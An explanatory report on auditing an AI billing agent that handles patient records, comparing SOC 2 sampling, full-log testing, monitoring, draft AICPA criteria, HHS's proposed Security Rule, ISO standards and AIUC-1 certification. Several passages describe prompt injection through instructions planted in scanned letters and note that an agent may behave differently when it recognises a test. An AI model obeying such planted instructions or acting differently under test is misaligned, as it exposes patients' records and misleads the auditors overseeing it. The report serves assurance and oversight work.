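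The sampled actions aren't independent if the auditor saves time by picking three runs and checking 20 actions in each. If one misread notice makes every action in a run wrong, the auditor has effectively tested three items, not 60, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 54%. Drawing each action separately from the whole period avoids this, but every copy of the agent could still misread the same notice on the same day.

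A model update can suddenly change the deviation rate. Suppose the agent follows the record-opening rule perfectly for the first 80 days of a 90-day period, then the AI developer updates the model and 5% of actions break the rule, producing 5,000 deviations in the last ten days. A random sample of 60 actions from the whole period still has a 72% chance of containing no deviations. The 3.8% bound holds for the period as a whole, since the average rate is only about 0.6%, but a customer who reads the report the following month is using an agent that breaks the rule in 5% of its actions.

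Changing an agent's instructions causes the same problem on a smaller scale. To get the 3.8% bound for each version, the auditor would need 60 clean items from each. If the company edits the instructions every week, the auditor would need 3,120 items for a 12-month period. The PCAOB standard lets auditors skip testing a control that the company has replaced, if the new one has been running long enough to test. However, an auditor's opinion on internal control under that standard applies to a single date. A Type 2 report covers the whole period, so the old versions still matter.

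A more practical approach is to concentrate samples after important changes. In one of COSO's examples, an agent posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence in a match exceeds a set threshold. More than one party must approve any change to the threshold, and entries are sampled afterwards to confirm that they are still accurate. The billing company could do the same whenever it introduces a new model, tool or source of text.

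Sampling is even less reliable for hostile inputs, because an attacker chooses them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one in 5,000 involves a scanned letter with a planted instruction, and the agent obeys it every time. That makes two deviations a day, and a sample of 60 actions has about a 1% chance of including one. An attacker who finds wording that works could put it in letters to every clinic next week. The deviation rate could then rise well above last quarter's, no matter how many items the auditor checked.

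### Testing every action

The agent's actions are already logged, so the auditor could test all of them. Forvis Mazars' *Modernizing Assurance* (2026) lists full-population transaction testing among the uses of AI in SOC examinations. The AICPA has published non-binding answers on automated tools in financial audits, including ways to analyse populations, according to RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025).

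A simple patient-matching program can check the record-opening rule without AI. If it examines 900,000 actions and finds 37 mismatches, the auditor has a count and doesn't need an upper bound.

Some mismatches will be legitimate, though. For example, a newborn's claim may require the mother's record. If the program wrongly flags 0.5% of 10,000 daily actions, someone must clear 50 false alarms a day. The auditor must also confirm that the log is complete and that the program applies the rule correctly, since an error in the program affects the whole result.

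The rule on attachments is harder to check because the log records which documents the agent sent but not which ones the insurer needed. An auditor could have a second model read every attachment, but it might miss the same faults the agent missed. For this rule, a random sample that a person reads carefully is still better evidence, though it has the limits of any sample.

### Repeated trials

The auditor can also look at how the company tests the agent. COSO lists performance testing, in which a company runs an AI system on test cases to check its accuracy and try unusual situations. Because an agent's behaviour varies, it makes sense to run each case many times.

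Suppose the billing company runs 40 old claims 50 times each and finds no deviations in 2,000 runs. Putting n = 2,000 into the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.1%, which is valid only for those 40 claims. If faults depend mainly on the type of claim, the company has tested 40 items, and the bound for other claims is 5.6%, assuming that it chose the 40 at random. The company would learn more about live work by running 2,000 different claims once each, though repeating the same claims does show how consistent the agent is.

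Trials are most useful for events that live samples rarely include. The company can plant instructions in 200 test letters, whereas an auditor might wait months for such a letter to appear in a random sample. If the agent ignores the instructions in all 200, that is good evidence that it will ignore similar ones, but only weak evidence that it will resist new attacks. The agent may also recognise a test and behave differently, so the auditor should check that the trials used the same version, tools and kinds of document as live claims.

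### Continuous monitoring

Deloitte reads COSO's guidance as calling for a shift from assurance at a point in time to continuing checks on performance and risk. The billing company could, for example, track how often the agent's access requests fail and how often insurers return its claims, and alert Cole when either figure jumps. This monitoring would probably catch the day-81 model update within hours.

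A slow decline is harder to catch. Suppose the monitor raises an alert when returned claims rise 20% above the previous month's average. Returns that grow by 2% a week would never trigger it, yet they would nearly triple in a year. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline from a known version of the agent would catch this rise. COSO also warns that continuing checks may miss gradual decline in general, and recommends separate evaluations using historical and hypothetical data.

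The auditor can also sample how people respond to monitoring alerts. If the system raised 70 alerts during the period, the auditor can pick 25 and check whether Cole investigated each one and what she did. Sampling suits these responses because people make them at a human pace, as with any ordinary manual control.

COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may have to change, with companies relying more on tolerances for several measures at once. This is reasonable for faults that the company can correct, such as an unnecessary attachment that goes no further than a test queue. It is risky as a general rule, because under SOC 2 the company writes its own controls and so could set its own tolerance. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, a 1% tolerance permits 100 deviations a day. The auditor would have to ask whether that is compatible with what the company promised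 its customers. HIPAA's limits on disclosure don't include a permitted error rate.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | An upper bound on the average deviation rate for the period | Rare faults, and the rate after a change |
| Test of every logged action | The number of breaches of a rule that a program can check | Actions outside the log, and rules that need judgement |
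| Repeated trials | How consistently one version handles the chosen cases | How it handles other cases, or live work |
| Continuous monitoring | Sudden changes in whatever the company measures | Slow decline, and anything it doesn't measure |

The company can make the auditor's job much easier by moving rules from the agent into fixed programs. If the records system refuses every request for a patient who isn't on the claim, the auditor can try one permitted request and one forbidden one, check that nobody has changed the program, and rely on the result as with any automated control. The auditor still has to confirm that the agent has no other route to the records. The expensive methods are then needed mainly for judgements such as which documents to attach.

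### The AICPA's practice aid

On 13 October 2026, the AICPA released a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors* (AICPA, *Audit & Assurance*). *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) describes its two sections. The first covers the client's use of AI, including how AI differs from conventional automation and how the quality, completeness and relevance of data affect an AI system's reliability. The second covers the AI tools that auditors use themselves.

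*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) explains that the distinction may affect the auditor's assessment of risk. That assessment largely determines how much evidence the auditor gathers, so the distinction matters for testing. An auditor who has read the aid should be more hesitant to test an agent only once, as they would a fixed program.

The aid concerns audits of financial statements, so it doesn't set sample sizes or tests for SOC 2 examinations. It is also incomplete on the point that matters most here. Bacudo reports that the AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. The AICPA has separately published guidance on how a service company's use of AI may affect SOC 1 and SOC 2 work. (Its proposed changes to the attestation standards are a different project.)

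### SOC 2 evidence was already in dispute

Some auditors say that others were not testing ordinary SOC 2 controls properly even before agents complicated the work. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, describes software vendors that promise SOC 2 "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors can't issue the reports, so some refer clients to networks of accounting firms, with marketing that alludes to thousands of reports a year.

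Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the magazine that any five reports from such a provider are identical apart from the client's logo. According to the article, rushed examinations may also rely too heavily on inquiry, the weakest of the four methods. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. O'Brien and the other critics quoted work for firms that compete with the fast providers, so they have a commercial interest in criticizing them. The article gives no count of bad reports.

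Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their work. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* of 13 May 2026 includes an article on engagement hours as a risk factor in SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a firm's engagements are "nonconforming" if they all have the same reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, regardless of the clients' risks. Nonconforming engagements don't meet professional standards in all material respects.

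One file is often not enough to reveal this, so a reviewer who suspects a problem will often compare about five engagements from different partners. The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process. The Journal of Accountancy article *SOC Engagements* warned in April that an auditor's independence is at risk if a deal with a tool vendor limits the auditor's control over scope, timing or access to evidence.

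The same tools could help with agents, because they connect to a client's systems and automatically collect the evidence needed to test every logged action. But someone still has to decide which rule to check the log entries against, and check whether abandoned runs are missing.

An agent makes a standard sample size harder to defend. Suppose an audit firm tests 25 items for every client. One client's engineers approve 1,200 changes a year, while the billing company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day under several versions of its instructions. The firm could write "25 items tested, no exceptions noted" in both reports. A clinic reading the billing company's report should ask how the auditor chose the 25 items, what list they came from and which versions of the instructions they covered.

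## How are the AICPA, HHS and ISO changing their rules?

The AICPA and HHS have each proposed changes that would give an auditor or investigator more to ask about the billing agent, but neither proposal was in force in December 2026. The AICPA's additions on AI are illustrations, and a company does not have to follow every one. HHS's additions would be law if HHS adopted them. ISO has written separate standards for AI but has not changed the Annex A controls in ISO/IEC 27001 since 2022.

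### A shorter set of SOC 2 criteria

In late October 2026, the AICPA released an exposure draft of the 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria for comment. Unlike the 2022 revision, it would change the criteria themselves. The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). Claims made before the draft's release that the AICPA has proposed nothing on AI are out of date.

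*The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the AICPA's proposal. Fitzgerald works for Secureframe, which sells software to help clients get through SOC 2, so the company gains if readers think they have a lot to prepare, but her counts are easy to check against the draft. The total would fall from 61 criteria to 50. The common criteria would fall from 33 to 20, while availability would gain a criterion on testing recovery and confidentiality would gain one on disposing of data.

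| Subject | 2017 series and number of criteria | Draft series and number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | CC1: 5 | CC1: 2 |
| Communication and information | CC2: 3 | CC2: 2 |
| Risk assessment | CC3: 4 | CC3: 3 |
| Monitoring | CC4: 2 | CC4: 1 |
| Control activities | CC5: 3 | No separate series |
| Logical and physical access | CC6: 8 | CC5: 6 |
| System operations | CC7: 5 | CC6: 2 |
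| Change management | CC8: 1 | CC7: 3 |
| Risk mitigation, becoming vendor management | CC9: 2 | CC8: 1 |

The draft's new numbering of the criteria will confuse people for a while. CC8.1 currently covers approval of changes, including changes to the billing agent's code, but in the draft it covers vendors. The AICPA has not published an official table matching old criteria to new ones, and Fitzgerald warns that any such table, including hers, is an interpretation.

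The first five series in the 2017 criteria contain 17 criteria taken from COSO's general framework. The draft drops the references to COSO and covers the same subjects in eight criteria, a much deeper cut than in the technical series, which go from 16 to 12. Most of the criteria that only a human can satisfy, such as those on ethical values and competent individuals, are among the 17, so less of SOC 2 would be about people. The AICPA says the change is meant to remove overlap, and agents don't seem to have been a factor.

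### What the AI points of focus would add

Umesh lists the subjects of the new points of focus. The questions below are examples of what an auditor might ask the billing company, not the AICPA's wording.

| Subject | A question about the billing agent | What the answer wouldn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Who approved the agent, and who can stop it? | Whether anybody authorised a particular action |
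| Model monitoring | Would the company notice if a new model behaved differently? | How many errors are too many |
| Prompt manipulation | What does the agent do with a scanned letter that contains instructions? | How it would respond to a new kind of attack |
| Data poisoning and training data | Could somebody tamper with old claims used to retrain a model? | Anything about a hosted model that the company can't retrain |
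| AI-generated outputs | Can a clinic tell that an agent wrote the correction? | Whether the correction is right |
| Automated decisions | Which claims may the agent resubmit without approval? | Whether a second agent is an adequate approver |

Model monitoring and prompt manipulation are probably the most useful of these. Model monitoring partly addresses the assumption that behaviour is repeatable, because it gives the auditor a reason to ask what the company does between tests. Prompt manipulation covers planted instructions, which an access review can't reveal.

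Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found AI in 17 of the draft's 50 criteria, including 12 of the 20 common criteria. A point of focus under draft CC5.3, one of the access criteria, covers AI tools that the company never approved. This would help with agents that an employee connects by clicking "allow" on a consent screen, since the auditor could ask how the company looks for them. It would help less with access that is approved but too broad.

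Under draft CC8.1, the billing company would consider the outside components its system depends on. The draft defines these broadly enough to cover AI models, programming interfaces and plugins. The company has a contract with its AI developer and probably already reviews it as a vendor. But it may never have reviewed the free plugin that the agent uses to read scanned letters, because nobody had to buy it. It is less clear whether the company should evaluate a model again each time the developer updates it. The safest reading is that it should, because an evaluation of the earlier version is poor evidence about the updated one.

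The draft's points of focus on processing integrity cover AI in a system's inputs, processing and outputs. They are the part of the draft that comes closest to addressing whether the agent's corrections are accurate, but they wouldn't apply to the billing company if its report covered only security.

Like the existing points of focus, these are not individually required, so an auditor couldn't report an exception just because the billing company had no control labelled "prompt manipulation". But if a planted instruction led the agent to send records to the wrong insurer, and the company had nothing in place to prevent or detect this, the auditor could conclude that the company hadn't met the access criterion. The company could hardly argue that the risk was obscure, because the AICPA had listed it.

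Fitzgerald reports that the AICPA is still developing guidance on how to apply the criteria to AI components. Until that guidance is available, accounting firms may have to devise their own tests for model monitoring, so two auditors could test the same agent quite differently.

### Accountability may lose its own criterion

Fitzgerald names four 2017 criteria that have no direct successor in the draft. Two of them are CC1.3, which covers reporting lines, authority and responsibility, and CC1.5, which covers individual accountability. CC1.5 has a point of focus on excessive pressure, which is the best basis in the current criteria for questioning how hard the agent's instructions push it to finish.

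These ideas may have moved elsewhere in the draft. The new points on AI governance could partly cover them, and the draft replaces "board of directors" with "those charged with governance", which makes it easier to say who is responsible in a small company without a board. Still, a point of focus is a weak replacement for a criterion. A company that has replaced its clerks with an agent needs a person such as Ruth Cole to answer for every correction, so this seems a bad time to drop the criterion that requires this accountability.

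The draft's treatment of competence is less clear. It cuts the control environment series from five criteria to two, so it presumably combines competence with other subjects. Nothing in Fitzgerald's account suggests that the competence requirement extends to software. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is testing before release, which would belong under change management or model monitoring.

The draft expands change management from one criterion to three, which Fitzgerald takes as a sign of more specific expectations about how companies authorise, test and approve changes. If testing had its own criterion, an auditor could report that a company hadn't tested an agent's code changes, even if every approval was in order. But the extra criteria wouldn't make a second agent any more likely to notice the first one's mistakes. To address that, the draft would also have to require an approver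 who is independent in fact, or a human approver for certain changes.

Fitzgerald doesn't cover non-human identities, access reviews or separation of duties. The AICPA lets anybody with a free account on its website download the draft, and four questions depend on its exact wording:

- Do the access criteria still come with points of focus that name software and service accounts, as the 2022 version does?
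- Can a company review the rules that issue credentials instead of each account?
- What has happened to the consideration of segregation of duties that now sits under CC5.1, in the series the AICPA is removing?
- Does any criterion still require a person to answer for a control?

A company that runs agents has good reason to put these in a comment letter if the text doesn't answer them.

### The first report under the new criteria

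The AICPA proposes to apply the new criteria to engagements beginning on or after 31 December 2027, and would allow earlier use. For a Type 2 report, it's unclear when an engagement begins. Suppose the billing company's audit period runs from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028. It signs the engagement letter in June 2027, and the auditor starts testing in February 2028. The 2017 criteria apply if the engagement begins with the letter, but the new ones apply if it begins with the testing. Fitzgerald expects accounting firms may differ on this and advises companies to ask.

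Under the first reading, the billing company's first report under the new criteria would cover the year to June 2029, and its clinics would receive it that summer or autumn. By then the agent will have gone through several models. The AICPA could also change the text after the comment period, or finish later than planned.

### System descriptions

In November 2026, the AICPA also asked for comments on new criteria for the system description that management writes for a SOC 2 report, O'Bannon reported. Because these are criteria rather than points of focus, the auditor's opinion has to cover them.

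Fitzgerald was still waiting for the details when she wrote on 11 November. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast for companies and auditors, lists management's description and the audit team's competence among the things AI may affect. The billing company can now describe its agent in one line under "software" that gives the product's name. A clinic would learn much more if the company had to state what work the agent does without approval, which records it can open and which outside developer's model reads them.

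This kind of disclosure wouldn't make any of the six assumptions hold. The agent's account could still be missing from the access review, and its reviewer could still make the same mistakes as the agent. But a clinic that knows an agent corrects its claims can at least ask about both problems.

### Stricter standards for the auditor

The AICPA's third project would revise the attestation standards, the rules accountants follow in SOC 2 and similar engagements. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board published two drafts, on 26 February and 25 March 2026. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, section 105 applies to every attestation engagement, and section 205 adds requirements for examinations in which the auditor assesses management's claims. A SOC 2 auditor has to follow both sections, and the drafts would revise both.

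AICPA staff cite demand for services in areas such as sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity as a reason for this project, and two of the new sections are about sustainability reports. AI agents did not prompt the project. A more general reason for it is that accountants often borrow from the standards for financial statements when the attestation standards don't cover a point, and Journal of Accountancy says this can lead to inappropriate differences in practice.

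The parts of the proposals on risk and evidence matter most for agents. The proposals would strengthen the auditor's risk assessment and evaluation of evidence, according to CertPro (2026), which summarises a second article from the same magazine. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* suggests that SOC 2 auditors could pay more attention to whether evidence is complete and reliable. This is a vendor's prediction about a draft, but a reasonable one. An auditor checking for completeness and reliability would ask whether the list of the billing agent's runs includes those it abandoned, and whether the agent could have written any of the records offered as proof of approval.

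So these drafts partly correct the assumption of repeatable behaviour, since an auditor who assesses risk properly is less likely to treat an agent as a fixed program. They wouldn't specify how many actions to test. Unlike the new points of focus, they would bind auditors directly, but they are the furthest from taking effect. Comments closed on 30 June 2026, the AICPA expects to adopt the changes in 2027, and they would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. GAO, the US government's audit office, told the AICPA it saw no significant problem with that date if the final standards are out by 30 June 2027. An accounting firm could use the new section 205 early, but only together with the new section 105.

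(The AICPA has also launched an AI certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October. Like NIST's control overlays for AI, it is an addition to SOC 2 rather than a change in the criteria.)

### HHS's proposed Security Rule

HHS's January 2025 proposal would do more to address agents than the AICPA's draft, mainly because it would add "technology assets" to requirements that now mention only people. That term includes software, so it covers the billing agent whether or not the agent counts as a user.

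| Proposed requirement | What it would mean for the billing agent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A unique identifier for each user and technology asset | The agent could no longer share a name with the reporting script | One name might still cover 20 copies, with no record of who asked |
| A written inventory with the version of each asset and the person accountable for it | The agent would need an entry and an owner | The entry would be wrong as soon as the developer changed the model |
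| A map of how ePHI moves through the company's systems and out of them | The map would show records going to the developer's servers | Whether the agent needed to send them |
| Real-time monitoring for unauthorised activity | An alert could go out during a search of other patients' files | A search that the agent's permissions allow |
| Training at least once every 12 months | Cole and the engineers would have to attend | The agent, which is not a workforce member |

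The changes in the first two rows would fix much of the identity problem. HIPAA does not currently require a company to name a person accountable for a piece of software. The company would have to update the inventory at least once a year and whenever a change in its operations might affect ePHI. A new model should count as such a change, but the company can record it only if the developer discloses the change.

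In its commentary on the proposed rule, HHS expects companies to include AI tools that handle ePHI in their inventories. It also expects their risk analysis to consider how much and what type of ePHI a tool can reach, who receives the data and who receives the output. These are good questions to ask about the billing agent, and asking who receives the data would immediately identify the hosted model. Because these expectations appear only in the commentary, an investigator could cite them as evidence of what a thorough analysis looks like, but the duty itself would come from the rule's general wording on inventories and risk analysis, which doesn't mention AI.

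The proposal would also end most of the distinction between required and addressable specifications, so the billing company could no longer substitute an alternative for the access review. The review would have to cover software, which would fix the omission of service accounts but not the problem of short-lived agents.

Under HHS's proposed rule, a billing company would have one hour to end a departing clerk's access. If the clerk also had access to a clinic's own system, the company would have to tell the clinic within 24 hours. Neither deadline would apply when the company retired an agent. HHS could still make a small change to the text in the final rule so that the same deadlines apply when a company withdraws a technology asset.

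The proposal would also require a company to audit its own compliance with the Security Rule at least once every 12 months. This would give the "annual HIPAA audit" that consultants sell a basis in the regulation, which it now lacks, though a company could do the work itself. Each business associate would also have to verify in writing every year that it had the required technical safeguards. The billing company would give its verification to its clinics and collect one from the AI developer. The developer's verification would be useful evidence that it encrypts its data, but it wouldn't show that the model follows instructions.

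The proposal leaves two of the six assumptions largely unchanged. It doesn't require an independent approver for code changes. It also revises only the Security Rule. The good-faith exception for viewing a record by mistake is in the Breach Notification Rule, so it would still refer to a workforce member or a "person".

As of December 2026, HHS had not finalised the proposal. Its regulatory agenda projects final action in July 2027, but HHS has already pushed that date back, and the agenda doesn't oblige it to act. Health care organisations have objected strongly to the cost, which HHS estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. HHS could also narrow the rule or drop it. Under the proposed timetable, a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would have another 180 days to comply. If HHS published it in July 2027, the billing company would have until roughly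 March 2028.

### ISO's separate standards for AI

ISO has mostly dealt with AI by publishing new standards alongside ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is the main one that a company can be audited against. One of its Annex A controls requires a company to keep event logs, at least while the AI system is in use. Others cover monitoring the system in operation and using it only for its intended purpose. A certification auditor can raise a nonconformity over any of these controls unless the company has justified leaving it out.

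These controls help with attribution and with changes in behaviour, but they apply to AI systems in general, and ISO wrote them in 2023, before companies used agents widely. The logging control doesn't require entries to show who asked for an action or which agent called which. ISO also uses common wording across its management standards, so the competence clause in ISO/IEC 42001, like the one in ISO/IEC 27001, is about human "persons" doing work under the company's control.

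ISO added two companion standards in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors. It places no requirements on the billing company. It should mean that whoever audits the company's agent knows something about AI, but the auditor will still have to work from samples.

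ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27091, which deals with privacy in AI systems, were also in draft in 2025. ISO/IEC 27090 covers some of the same risks as the AICPA's new points of focus, such as data poisoning. Like ISO/IEC 27002, it is guidance, so auditors can't base a nonconformity on it. The two drafts cover AI systems in general, not agents specifically.

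ISO/IEC 27001 has had one amendment since 2022, which added a requirement to consider climate change. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so it should decide by 2027 whether to revise this one. If a revision took three years and companies had another three to move to the new edition, as they did last time, some could hold certificates under the present text until about 2033. Annex A takes its controls from ISO/IEC 27002, so a revision of ISO/IEC 27002 would be the natural place to make the advice on non-human identities enforceable by auditors.

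The assumption that people do the work affects the length of an ISO audit. Under ISO/IEC 27006-1, the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 27001 calculate audit time starting from the number of people doing work under the company's control. They can add days for complex systems. When the billing company replaced 12 clerks with one agent and a supervisor, its headcount fell by 11, so it may have qualified for a shorter audit even though the agent opened as many patient records as the clerks had.

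## What do auditors use until the rules change?

The billing company's clinics will probably receive SOC 2 reports based on the 2017 criteria for at least another year, and the current HIPAA rule and ISO controls also remain in force. Meanwhile, auditors can ask better questions under the existing criteria, and the company can buy an extra assessment designed for AI. Better questions would fix many of the problems with identity and access. But someone has to test the agent to learn how it behaves, and most of the extra assessments don't require testing.

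### What an auditor can ask for now

SOC 2 auditors have no standard list of questions about agents. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants who examine AI systems lack a comprehensive framework. The vendor first has to consider its own AI risks, and its conclusions help determine what the auditor measures.

Auditors can use a list in *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC certifies AI agents, so it gains if auditors ask for more evidence. For high-risk uses, the list includes model versions, instructions, tools, permissions, approval points and the AI provider's duty to announce changes. A SOC 2 auditor can already ask for most of this under the 2017 criteria.

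| Request | Criterion | What to check for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of agents, with owners and credentials | CC6.1 | Whether it matches the service accounts and keys in use |
| Model versions and instructions, with dates | CC8.1 | Whether somebody tested and approved each one before live use |
| Records of tool calls, including refusals | CC7.2, on monitoring for anomalies | Whether anybody followed up when the agent met a refusal |
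| Approvals of access and code changes | CC6.2 and CC8.1 | Whether the approver used their own login, and what they saw |
| The contract with the AI developer | CC9.2, on vendor risk | Whether the developer must give notice before replacing the model |

The company doesn't have to keep its records in this form. If it has no log of tool calls, the auditor should ask how else it would notice the agent searching through 60 patients' files. If it has no other way, the auditor can conclude that the company's monitoring is badly designed, even though no criterion mentions tool calls.

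### Two clean reports

Suppose the billing company has a rival that uses the same agent software and hosted model. Each company edits its agent's instructions about once a week, and the AI developer replaces the model three times during the year.

The billing company keeps the instructions in a settings screen, outside its code repository. Its change control covers "application code", so the auditor picks 25 of the year's 1,200 code changes, finds an approval for each, and reports no exceptions. Nobody has looked at the 50 or so edits to the instructions, or at the three new models.

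The rival's control covers code, instructions, models and tools. Its auditor also tests 25 code changes, along with ten edits to the instructions and all three model changes. The auditor checks that the rival ran its own tests before each new model handled live claims, then has the agent request the record of a patient with no rejected claim. The records system denies the request. This auditor reports no exceptions either.

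The two opinions could be identical. Each company wrote its own control, and each auditor tested the control as written. The first auditor still did a worse job. One edit to the instructions can alter every correction the agent makes, so a change control that leaves out the instructions is probably not suitably designed. A clinic can tell the two reports apart only by reading the system description and the list of tests.

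### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification for individual agents that AIUC launched in 2025. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared it to SOC 2, which gave young companies a way to win large customers' trust (Fortune, 2025). The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

An audit firm that AIUC has accredited checks the company's evidence, AIUC tests the agent, and AIUC then issues the certificate. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), from the first firm to be accredited, describes four steps that take most companies four to eight weeks:

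1. AIUC and the company look for gaps in its policies, technical safeguards and tests.
2. AIUC helps the company fill them.
3. AIUC tests the agent in production for problems such as planted instructions, data leaks, invented facts and unsafe tool calls.
4. The audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

*AIUC-1 Certification Services*, from the provisionally accredited firm Sensiba, describes a slightly different division of labour, in which the auditor collects the evidence and deals with gaps before the technical tests. In both accounts the auditor finishes after AIUC has tested the agent. The certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which holds the certificate.

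AIUC's filing gives the example of an agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look at the settings that restrict the agent's tools, any caps on transactions, and the log of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent act outside its authority. For the billing agent, the tester might plant an instruction in a scanned letter and see whether the agent opens another patient's record. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of this part of the standard, marks the test as mandatory, though none of the three security regimes requires anything like it.

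CFO Dive reported that the accounting firm KPMG had its document-processing agent certified after more than 900 technical tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, though there may have been minor ones. The tests were designed to make the agent fail, so they are better than a random sample at finding weaknesses but can't give a failure rate for ordinary work. Even if they had been 900 random samples of live work with no failures, the sampling formula would give an upper bound of 0.26% on the deviation rate, or up to 26 deviations a day for an agent that takes 10,000 actions.

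Companies much like the billing company have been certified. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine calls itself the first agent-based financial operations platform to earn the certificate.

### The AICPA's joint offering

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering for AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), describes it as SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1. Bramwell reports that the two organizations call it the "first comprehensive, independent review of business risk" in this area.

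Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because each covers something the other lacks. A SOC 2 Type 2 report can show whether staff at the billing company used an approval step for a whole year, which a four-week assessment can't. AIUC-1 can show what the agent did when somebody attacked it, which SOC 2 auditors rarely check. But even when the two are sold together, the SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion and AIUC-1 is a private company's certificate, so a clinic should ask which statements the accountant's opinion covers. It should also check which SOC 2 categories are included, since the package still may not cover processing integrity.

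"Comprehensive" is also a generous word for a standard that leaves several of the most relevant controls optional.

### What AIUC-1 leaves optional

Under each requirement, AIUC lists things a company should do and things it may do. The optional ones include:

- a unique, verifiable identity for each agent
- permissions that cover a single subtask
- separation of duties across systems
- human approval of sensitive actions
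- logs of the full chain when one agent calls another
- logs that reveal tampering

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board stricter advice, proposing that every covered agent have a unique identity and no more access than its approved task requires. Under AIUC-1 as written, a certified billing agent could apparently still share an account with the reporting script.

AIUC-1 calls for access reviews at least every quarter. These reviews cover people with access to the AI system, such as staff who edit its settings or read its logs, so they don't help a reviewer find 3,000 short-lived agents.

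The standard's approach to change has a similar gap. Under the standard, a company should require approval when it selects a model, materially changes the agent's main instructions, or adds or removes safeguards, and it should test the new version first. Other changes also need approval if they have a material effect, such as a 10% change in test performance. Suppose an update lowers the share of claims the billing agent corrects properly from 96% to 90%. The score has fallen by less than 10%, but at 1,500 claims a week, faulty corrections have risen from 60 to 150, an increase of 150%. The company should therefore base its threshold on the error rate and set a lower one for mistakes that expose patients' records.

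It is also unclear whether "selecting" a model includes receiving an update that the AI developer released under the same name. In its advice to the Board, AIUC listed new model versions, tools, credentials and data sources as triggers for reassessment. The billing company would do better to follow that list than the certification text.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence about an agent

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask the billing company how it decides that a new version of its agent is ready, and read the test results for the last version. The auditor would not normally attack the agent to see what it does, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI.

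ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have the same three-year cycle as ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. startiso's *Module 5*, a training course, puts the first surveillance audit nine to 12 months after certification. By then an agent's model may have changed several times, but the auditor will still be checking the management system.

ISO certification has better outside supervision than AIUC-1. Accreditation bodies oversee the certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers their competence, their impartiality and the time they spend on an audit, according to AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC accredits its own auditors. He concludes that AIUC calls AIUC-1 a "standard" on its own authority. AIUC's partnership with the AICPA also lends AIUC-1 some of the AICPA's authority, but a business partner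 isn't an outside supervisor. Some firms work under both arrangements. BSI, for example, has three accreditations to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and also offers AIUC certification.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. It separates the duties of the company that makes a model from those of the company that builds an application on it. This separation suits the billing company, which can't control how its AI developer trains or updates the model but can ask for evidence.

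That evidence might come from the checks in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*. Under these guidelines, an auditor should check whether the provider decides how often and how thoroughly to audit a model based on its risks, and whether it has controls over data handling, model access and the integrity of updates. The billing company could ask its AI developer about these points when renewing the contract.

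The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that application providers use qualified assessors who are independent of the teams that build and run the system. It also recommends adversarial testing "where applicable", so the company and its assessor decide whether to test the agent this way. Such testing is surely applicable to an agent that reads letters from strangers.

STAR for AI is the Alliance's assurance programme based on the matrix. At the first level, a company assesses itself and publishes the answers. The second level adds third-party evidence. A clinic should ask which level a vendor has reached, because a first-level entry contains only the vendor's own answers.

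### NIST's control overlays

NIST keeps a large catalogue of security controls for information systems. An overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents working together.

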